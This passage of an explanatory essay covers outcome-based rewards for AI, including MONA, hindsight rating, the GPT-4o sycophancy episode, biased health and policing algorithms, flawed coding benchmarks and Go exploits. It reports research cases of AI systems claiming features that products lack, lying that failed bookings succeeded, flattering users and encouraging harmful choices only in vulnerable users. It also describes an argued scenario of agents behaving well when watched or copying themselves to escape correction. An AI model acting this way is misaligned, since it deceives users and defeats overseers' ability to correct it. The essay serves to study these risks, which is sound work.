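Another reader worried that an agent trained to please an overseer would be useless at real tasks, such as booking a table through a website. The developer expected it to be slow but not useless, because an overseer who wrongly approved of clicking on the menu would see the menu appear and should then approve of going back. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action. Overseers in MONA can therefore correct course during a task, unlike someone who rates an entire exercise plan on paper. They still have to judge each step before its later consequences are known, and those consequences never change the step's score.

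Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the developers had been too pessimistic about Move 37. When Lee Sedol returned to the board, he thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and Filan had the impression that commentators began to understand it once they had seen it. He suggested that a top player in 2016 might have rated it fairly highly, even if a strong amateur would not. He thought some of the unusual opening moves that later programs found were better examples, because their value became clear only after about ten more moves. The first reactions to Move 37 were less favourable than Filan's account suggests, and a player who finds a move interesting may still score a conventional one higher.

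He proposed an experiment to measure the loss directly. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, basing approval on forecasts from a program as strong as a good amateur, and see how far the new program surpassed the one giving approval. Go suits this because there is never any doubt about who won a game, so any shortfall compared with ordinary training would come from the overseer's limited foresight. Lindner liked the idea and expected that a good approval signal could lead to significantly superhuman play, though the program would miss some exceptional moves.

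His own optimism came from supervising research. He often recognises that a student's proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. However, a supervisor's reaction to a proposal is weak evidence of its value. Some excellent proposals fail, and supervisors rarely learn what became of the ones they turned down.

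### How large is the benefit?

Whether the protection is worth its price depends on how often outcome-based training would otherwise produce a hack, and how much harm the hack would do. In the exercise example, MONA gives a true benefit of 7. Suppose ordinary training finds the strength plan, worth 10, unless it learns the hack, worth 1. If h is the chance that it learns the hack, its average benefit is

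10(1 − h) + 1h = 10 − 9h

Ordinary training is then better if h is below one third. But if the hack did serious harm, worth −50 instead of 1, ordinary training would average 10 − 60h and would be better only if h were below 5%.

The experiments can't provide a realistic value of h, because the researchers designed the tasks to include a profitable hack that the agents could find. Even so, the agents did not always learn to use one. Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which two agents could earn more by agreeing in advance who would win each auction at a very low price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training set-up, so stronger training might have produced a different result.

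Hacking can also be very common in a form that MONA would not prevent. For example, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to impersonate its judge in most of its solutions. Each solution contained the whole trick, so there was no later reward for MONA to cut off. The case for MONA therefore depends on the rate of hacks that take several steps and that developers fail to notice, not on the overall rate of reward hacking.

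Developers can often deal with the hacks they notice by changing the reward and retraining. This works only if they can find a fix and replace the faulty system before it causes serious damage. Adding a monitor to the reward is riskier, because an agent that gets more reward when the monitor finds nothing may learn to evade it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

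In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify the loss of performance. They recommended improving monitoring first and reserving MONA for systems whose failures people could no longer detect or correct, or for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable. That advice depended on agents being able to do little damage at the time, so it needs fresh evidence for each more capable generation.

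## Does it help to judge results instead of proposals?

MONA's overseer rates each step before anyone knows the result, so the assistant gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer doubts. The overseer could instead wait to see the result. For example, a trainer who rated an exercise plan after the user had followed it for six weeks could give the strength plan the score it deserves. A person would still decide what counts as a good result.

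Waiting for real results slows training, and bad plans would harm users in the meantime. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid both problems by simulating the result and showing it to the rater.

### Showing raters a simulated result

Their main test was an online shop where a chatbot advises a customer on three products, such as televisions. The customer has one firm requirement, say 8K resolution, and otherwise wants the lowest price. The chatbot has the list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The real benefit to the customer is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product it is

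benefit = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops and said which service it preferred. In the ordinary version, it answered straight after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first chose what to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained smaller models on about 10,000 such comparisons. These are the results for one with seven billion parameters, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

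| When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that didn't meet their one requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

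Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Afterwards they told buyers whether the product met the requirement, and let them rate the chatbot again and return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
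| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was giving much worse advice. This is good evidence that ratings given before the result is known can mislead. However, people tested only the finished chatbots, and a language model gave all the ratings used in training. In a separate check, that model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

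The experiment mainly shows that hindsight stops a rater from overrating bad advice. When a rater underrates a good strategy, a simulated result helps only if the simulator correctly predicts that the strategy works. In the shop, the simulator only had to compare a product with a list of features. A simulator that had learned about exercise from human writing might predict a poor result for the strength plan, which would reinforce the rater's mistake.

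Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. The benefit fell only slightly with the weaker simulator, which supports this. But a chatbot could learn to recommend whatever the simulator consistently overrates, just as a policy learns to exploit the errors of a reward model.

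They also calculate how much a rater can miss by judging too early. Suppose each period brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the rater sees the results up to period N, counting from 0, the later ones can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, an answer can earn at most 10. A rater who sees only the first period could be wrong by up to 9. The maximum error falls to 1.1 after 21 periods and to less than 0.05 after 51. The calculation assumes that the rater sees everything in those periods, which is often untrue.

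In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one had them, and the customer bought it. The result looked fine because the racks were adjustable. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to showing the rater only the result of the purchase and no information about the other products.

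### Does seeing the result bring hacking back?

MONA's developers, Farquhar and colleagues, replied to this work. They accept that hindsight could reduce flattery, a one-step hack, but warn that it can encourage hacks that take several steps. They cite their loan experiment, in which approval based on a simulated decision taught the agent to pass on the applicant's nationality. For future superhuman systems, they would rather keep ratings independent of results and counter one-step hacks in other ways, such as helping the overseer.

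In another of their examples, an agent whose task is to make money on a computer discovers that it can create email accounts and send ransomware. An overseer who saw only the profit would approve. If the overseer had to approve each step in advance, the agent would have to justify opening the accounts before it had made any profit.

Similarly, a trainer who sees the results after six weeks may reward both the week of complete rest and the strength plan. Hindsight helps if the overseer can see both the result and how it came about. The shop experiment couldn't test for hacks that take several steps to earn a better rating, because the chatbot gave advice about only a single purchase.

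### The GPT-4o update

Companies already collect reactions from real users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

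An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If clicks have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 8 − 3w

flattering: 5 + 4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A small change in w around that point reverses what the model learns.

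OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also mentioned changes to memory and the use of fresher data, so its account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the clicks.

Before release, automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' unease was a better guide than the reactions of people who had used the model, though the case for grounded rewards might lead one to expect the opposite.

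An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the remedy in the shop experiment, where raters judged the chatbot only after they had learned more.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users over several rounds, collecting new conversations each time (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

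In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described a harmful desire, such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved when the model encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

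Most people probably would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. Collecting feedback from more people would not solve this problem, because the model can please each group in a different way.

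Paid raters are somewhat harder for a model to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user reveals a lot during a conversation, which the model could use to exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety examples, which helped little even when they made up 75% of the training data. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies but led the model to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

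These experiments show what a model can learn from flawed feedback, but not how often real users give it. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They thought an experiment with real people would be too expensive and, for some topics, ethically difficult.

### Is a user's reaction a consequence or a judgement?

Whether a thumbs-up reports a consequence or predicts one depends on what the user can perceive when they click:

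| Effect of the chatbot's answer | When the user can perceive it |
|---|---|
| A joke is funny | Immediately |
| Flattery feels pleasant | Immediately |
| A workout is tiring | The same day |
| A booking failed | When they look for the ticket |
| A cheaper dishwasher would have been suitable | Perhaps never |
| Smoking damages their health | Years later |

A user's prediction has the same weaknesses as an expert's, and the user often knows less. When a user approves of a false booking confirmation, their approval accurately reflects how pleasant the conversation was, but it also relies on the mistaken prediction that they will be able to travel.

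Flattery therefore passes Silver and Sutton's test for a grounded reward if the reward is meant to measure pleasure, but not if it is meant to measure whether the advice was good. A reward can be grounded in a real effect other than the one the user wanted.

Asking later helps only if the important effect has appeared by then. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good first experience, and they then rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers admit that this was unrealistic, but it is useful here because the users were judging something that had already happened. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which appeared too late to affect the rating.

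It matters who judges a result, as well as when, because users can't perceive everything that an instrument or an expert can. Someone may feel well while their blood pressure rises, and a programmer who reads a program's log can find an error that the user never sees.

### Letting users tune the reward

Silver and Sutton propose a way to combine users' reactions with measurements. A neural network serves as the reward function. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and produces a single number, which the agent trains on. The number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish.

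When the user reports how satisfied they are, training adjusts which measurements the reward function uses or how it combines them. The agent then learns from the adjusted reward function.

Here is how it could work for the exercise plans, with invented scores:

| Plan | Gain in activity | Fall in heart rate | User's satisfaction after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks that get longer | 7 | 6 | 7 |
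| Strength sessions that get heavier | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Complete rest for the first week | 12 | 1 | 2 |

If the reward is at first only the gain in activity, the assistant learns to recommend complete rest. Users then report that they are no fitter, and the reward function shifts half of its weight to heart rate. Strength training now scores 7.5 and the other two plans score 6.5, so the assistant switches to strength training. Nobody had to recognise in advance that this was the best plan, or that complete rest earned reward without making users fitter.

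This is an improvement on rewarding the agent directly for thumbs-up clicks, because flattery doesn't improve a user's heart rate. But the final standard is still the user's satisfaction, and users don't notice everything. If each user reports only after six weeks, the reward function is also corrected fewer than nine times a year. And if the agent plans far enough ahead, it could gain by influencing what users report, because their reports determine its future rewards.

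Silver and Sutton think that developers can often correct a faulty reward by trial and error. For example, they suggest that if an AI were maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

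### Can people keep correcting the reward?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, objected to this plan in April 2025. His first objection is that designers can't foresee how a capable agent will game a reward. An assistant rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise if it had the power. If the designer added a penalty for signs of distress, the assistant would have a reason to stop the user from showing distress. Byrnes argues that a system for choosing among combinations of measurements doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour when an agent maximises it strongly enough.

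He supports this with examples, not a proof that all combinations are bad. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but he claims nobody knows how to write one. The danger also depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only suggest exercise plans has few ways to force anyone to follow them.

Byrnes's second objection is that an agent good enough at planning will try to avoid being corrected. When developers notice that something is wrong with an agent today, they change the reward and train it again. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent collected points by circling instead of finishing the race, and a designer could respond by rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects such fixes to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough might behave well while people are watching, or copy itself to another computer before they intervene.

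Changing the reward after such an act would be too late. Byrnes compares the agent to a person who avoids an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person judges the plan to take it by their present goals and doesn't want those goals to change. Some people with an alcohol problem even take medication that makes drinking unpleasant. An agent could similarly act to protect its present goals from its developers.

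Making the agent care only about the next hour would reduce the risk, but Byrnes thinks it would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents useful. He therefore finds MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton on that point, though he regrets the conclusion.

The best reply came from a reader who suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. A system that cheats at its tasks is a poor product, so companies have a strong reason to find a solution, which could also make more powerful systems safe. The reader leaned towards this view but wasn't sure of it.

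Byrnes agreed that companies would probably fix obvious lying and cheating, since people can see it and penalise it. Another reader answered that such fixes may work in every case developers test and still fail in more extreme ones. The GPT-4o episode supports Byrnes's point, because OpenAI noticed the flattery within days. But in the booking experiment, removing the lies taught the model a less obvious way to avoid bad feedback, which supports the other reader's point.

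Another reply was that reinforcement learning might give an agent a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to do in people, instead of a single-minded pursuit of reward. Byrnes responded that today's language models get most of their behaviour from human text, while the agents he and Silver and Sutton have in mind would get nearly all of it from reinforcement learning. A health assistant that was first trained on human text and then for years on users' heart rates would fall in between, and it is unclear how much of its original behaviour would remain.

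## Does learning from outcomes escape human biases?

An AI system that learns from human text picks up human mistakes, and raters who share those mistakes will reward them. Silver and Sutton argue that contact with the real world can correct such mistakes. For example, an agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. With training material from 1,000 years ago it might have used religious terms, from 300 years ago Newtonian mechanics, and from 50 years ago quantum mechanics. Getting beyond each way of thinking required forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising principles to fit the results. Without contact with the real world, Silver and Sutton write, an agent will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

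Silver used the flat Earth to make a similar point in a 2026 interview with *Wired*. To see how training on outcomes would correct such a belief, suppose that the sun is directly overhead in one town at noon, and a model has to predict how far from overhead it is in another town 800 kilometres to the north. If the Earth were flat and the sun very far away, the answer would be zero degrees, and raters who believed in a flat Earth would reward that answer. The measured angle is about 7.2 degrees, because 800 kilometres is about a fiftieth of the way round the Earth. A model rewarded for matching the measurement will learn to predict 7.2 degrees, even if everyone believes the answer is zero.

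Measuring outcomes can correct a mistake that nobody suspects, which is an advantage over improving the judge. Averaging more ratings doesn't remove a mistake that all the raters share, and a debate helps only if someone questions the mistake.

### Which beliefs can a result correct?

But one measurement doesn't rule out a flat Earth. A sun only about 6,300 kilometres above a flat Earth would also appear 7.2 degrees from overhead in the second town. The two theories' predictions differ clearly only over longer distances. In a town 4,000 kilometres away, the angle would be 36 degrees on a round Earth and about 32 degrees on a flat one. A learner that measured only in the first two towns could keep the wrong theory and still earn full reward.

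Newtonian mechanics is a more realistic example. Three hundred years ago, its predictions agreed with almost everything people could measure, so a learner rewarded for accurate predictions would have had little reason to abandon it. The slow rotation of Mercury's orbit differs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers didn't establish this until the nineteenth century. Learning from outcomes corrects a belief only as far as available measurements can show it is wrong.

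People also chose the experiments in this history, interpreted the results and overturned their own beliefs. So the history is good evidence that correcting a shared mistake takes experiments, but weaker evidence against human judgement in general. The people who changed their minds were judging results, much like a trainer who rates an exercise plan after six weeks.

Other beliefs can't be tested by any measurement. A user's heart rate can show that strength training works better than trainers thought, but not whether an extra hour of sleep is worth more than an extra hour of exercise, or how much enjoyment a user should give up for better health. The developers or the user have to answer these questions, because the answers determine the reward. A Fortune (2026) article about Silver's own company describes the reward as something "that the person training the model establishes".

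### Choosing what to measure

Even if everyone agrees on the goal, somebody has to choose a number to represent it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Doctors received information about their other patients in the top 45% and decided who should join.

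The developers wanted to predict which patients would need the most care, but they trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker patients usually cost more and insurers record costs carefully. Silver and Sutton also include cost among possible grounded signals. Although the program was a predictor rather than a reinforcement learning agent, it learned from measured results, not from anyone's opinion of a patient.

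Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The program did not use race as an input.

The program was close to unbiased in predicting costs. Black patients with a median score went on to cost an average of $5,147, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, unequal treatment had lowered Black patients' costs,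 so a program that predicted those costs accurately had to underestimate how ill they were.

To find out how many people this affected, the researchers simulated removing the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

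They also trained three new programs in the same way on different measures. These are the results for the 3% of patients that each program ranked highest:

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
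| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three measures were real outcomes, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them, but using the third put almost twice as many Black patients in the group as using the first. An evaluation based only on cost would have favoured the first program.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors weren't responsible for the whole difference. Still, choosing by predicted health would have corrected more of the bias than the doctors' judgement did.

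The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same inputs and training method but changed the training target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This bias was therefore easy to reduce once somebody had found it, but more cost data would not have revealed it. The researchers had to ask whether cost was a good measure of need and compare it with other evidence. Even the improved measure may have a similar flaw, because the records show a chronic illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

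### When past decisions shape the results

A program's own decisions can determine which results it learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crimes where they patrol, those crimes enter the records, and the software uses the records to plan the next patrols.

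In the simplest model from Ensign and colleagues, one officer covers two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, the district's count goes up by one. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would put the officer in A on 10/21, or 47.6%, of days. They prove that the officer will instead end up spending almost every day in B.

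A simplified version shows why. Let each year's patrols depend only on the previous year's records, and start with an even split. At the end of the first year, the records for A and B are in the ratio 10 to 11, which is correct. In the second year, the officer visits A less often and also finds slightly less crime per visit, so the difference counts twice and the ratio becomes 100 to 121. After n years it is 10ⁿ to 11ⁿ:

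| Years of records | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 25 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 0.8% |

The patrols reach the right division after one year and then move steadily away from it. This happens even though the officer records every crime truthfully and nobody is prejudiced against B.

If the districts have equal crime rates, the model preserves any imbalance in the initial records. In the Oakland, California, data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If crime in the two were equal, the model would almost certainly settle at around 62% of patrols in the first district, even if it had more recorded incidents only because police used to go there more often. That split would last indefinitely, and each day's new records would appear to confirm it.

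Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of actual drug use in Oakland. By those estimates, the first of these two districts should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the model sent it all of them. Including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police go, reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program used in Los Angeles and other American cities. Its recommendations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct division of patrols.

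They propose discarding some of the records. If a share x of patrols goes to A, the software keeps each crime found in A with probability 1 − x and each crime found in B with probability x. The records then grow at these rates:

A: x × 10% × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × 11% × x

The ratio of the two rates is 10 to 11 for any value of x, so the patrols no longer affect what the software learns about the districts. This correction worked in the simulations, including those with PredPol. But it assumes that officers are equally likely to record a crime in either district. If they search more people in B and charge them for offences they would overlook in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed and that their solution might fail as a result.

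Many other decisions determine which results can be observed. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and a parole board finds out whether people reoffend only if it releases them. If a lender refuses loans to a group because it wrongly believes they won't repay, it will never see the repayments that would show its mistake.

A learner can avoid this trap by continuing to try options that look bad in its records. In the policing model, sending the officer to each district equally often would reveal the true crime rates. AlphaGo Zero explored randomly for the same purpose and sacrificed only some practice games, whereas a lender would have to make loans it expected to lose money on. Exploration wouldn't help if the recorded results were biased, as in the MONA paper's loan experiment, where the records favoured applicants of certain nationalities.

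### When the automatic check is wrong

A person has to write a program's tests, though running them seems to leave less room for human bias than a crime record does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and the existing code, then changes the code without seeing the tests. It solves the problem only if the changed code passes all the tests.

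Three software engineers had already reviewed each problem in this benchmark before OpenAI included it. In the later audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had selected problems that models found difficult, so the rate is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it.

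In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict and rejected programs that worked. In one problem, a tool has to recognise a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer added as part of the solution. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests covers three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one.

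OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review in which a researcher made the final judgement flagged 27.4% of tasks, and software engineers flagged 34.1%. The problems included tests that were too strict and tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed.

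The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, and memorised solutions may explain others. In the audit of the earlier benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned both the setting and the software version that introduced it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

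Both benchmarks are for testing finished models, so the audits don't show how many tests used in training are faulty. But developers also train models on tests of the same kind, where the same errors would affect the reward. A test that accepts only one function name would give no reward to a program that works under another name, just as the trainer's low score discouraged strength training. The model would learn to guess the original programmer's choices, and longer training would only improve its guesses. A test that checks too little would reward unfinished work.

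OpenAI explains that programmers wrote many of these tests to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. To find the faulty tests, people had to read programs that had failed them and recognise that the programs worked. Human judgement therefore corrected the automatic check, with help from AI agents that ran the tests and inspected the code. A faulty test at least stays the same while people examine it, and correcting it makes the grading of every later attempt more accurate.

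### When other people are part of the task

Learning without human data removes human habits, but some of those habits are useful because other people share them. If drivers had no rules and learned only from collisions, they might all settle on the left side of the road or all on the right, and either would work. But a driver who had practised only among people who kept left would be dangerous in a country where everyone keeps right.

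Everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Having several equilibria does no harm in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy from any of them guarantees the same minimum average result against every opponent, including one who plays very differently. This is why a program can practise chess or Go against itself and then beat people. The guarantee disappears when there are more players or when players need to cooperate.

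*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, but they can still support each other's armies. All players choose their moves at the same time, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders.

Their program, DORA, learned entirely by playing against itself. On each turn, one network proposes promising moves for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves, and training adjusts both networks to match it. DORA can't learn that a move is good if the network never proposes it, so the program also tries small variations on the moves it already rates highly. Choosing moves at random would rarely work.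 In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two of Austria's possible moves avoid trouble, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million attempts.

DORA became superhuman at a version of the game with only two players, France and Austria. They then trained it on the full game and played it against programs that had started from human games:

| Players | Result |
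|---|---|
| Six copies of DORA and one program based on human games | The program based on human games did extremely badly |
| One copy of DORA and six programs based on human games | DORA underperformed |

So each kind of program had trouble when most of the others played in the other style. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had probably led DORA to an equilibrium incompatible with typical human play. Their tests used programs that imitate people to some extent, but *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) cites similar failures with real people and human-like programs, in Diplomacy and in the cooperative card game Hanabi. It adds that even infinite computing power and memory would not guarantee good play with humans in such games. For instance, if a game involved free conversation, programs that had learned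 only from one another would almost certainly not learn to speak English.

The 2022 work addressed this by combining self-play with a pull towards human behaviour. The program still learned from the results of games, but it was less free to depart from the way people play. The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts, and report that the method produces a strong agent that performs well with people.

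These results do not show that outcomes are a poor training signal. DORA learned from real wins and losses, but it played only against copies of itself, so it learned what its moves led to when no people were playing. Training on games against people would have taught it human conventions too, but it would have needed far more games than people could play. Human data was a more practical way to learn how people behave.

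A health assistant has the same problem if it practises on simulated users. It might find a plan that works very well for someone who never skips a session, and then recommend it to people who skip half of them. Records of how real people respond to advice would improve the assistant, even if those people often behave unwisely.

### Mistakes that people would not make

Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses of its own. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which had learned Go mainly by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is normally superhuman.

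The attacking program was not good at Go, but it beat KataGo with a trap. It let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a closed loop, and then surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo treated the loop as safe until it was too late to save it. The same trap worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

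The reward for winning was correct in every one of KataGo's training games, so the measure was not at fault. The error probably persisted because copies of KataGo rarely built such positions against one another, so misjudging them seldom made it lose. The officer who stops visiting district A has the same problem, since neither learner collects the results that would correct it. A human judge could have helped KataGo, because a moderately good Go player can see that the ring is in danger and would have marked down its moves.

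Adding the missing experience to training has not removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on positions people had constructed to show the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against an attacker newly trained to beat the repaired program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.
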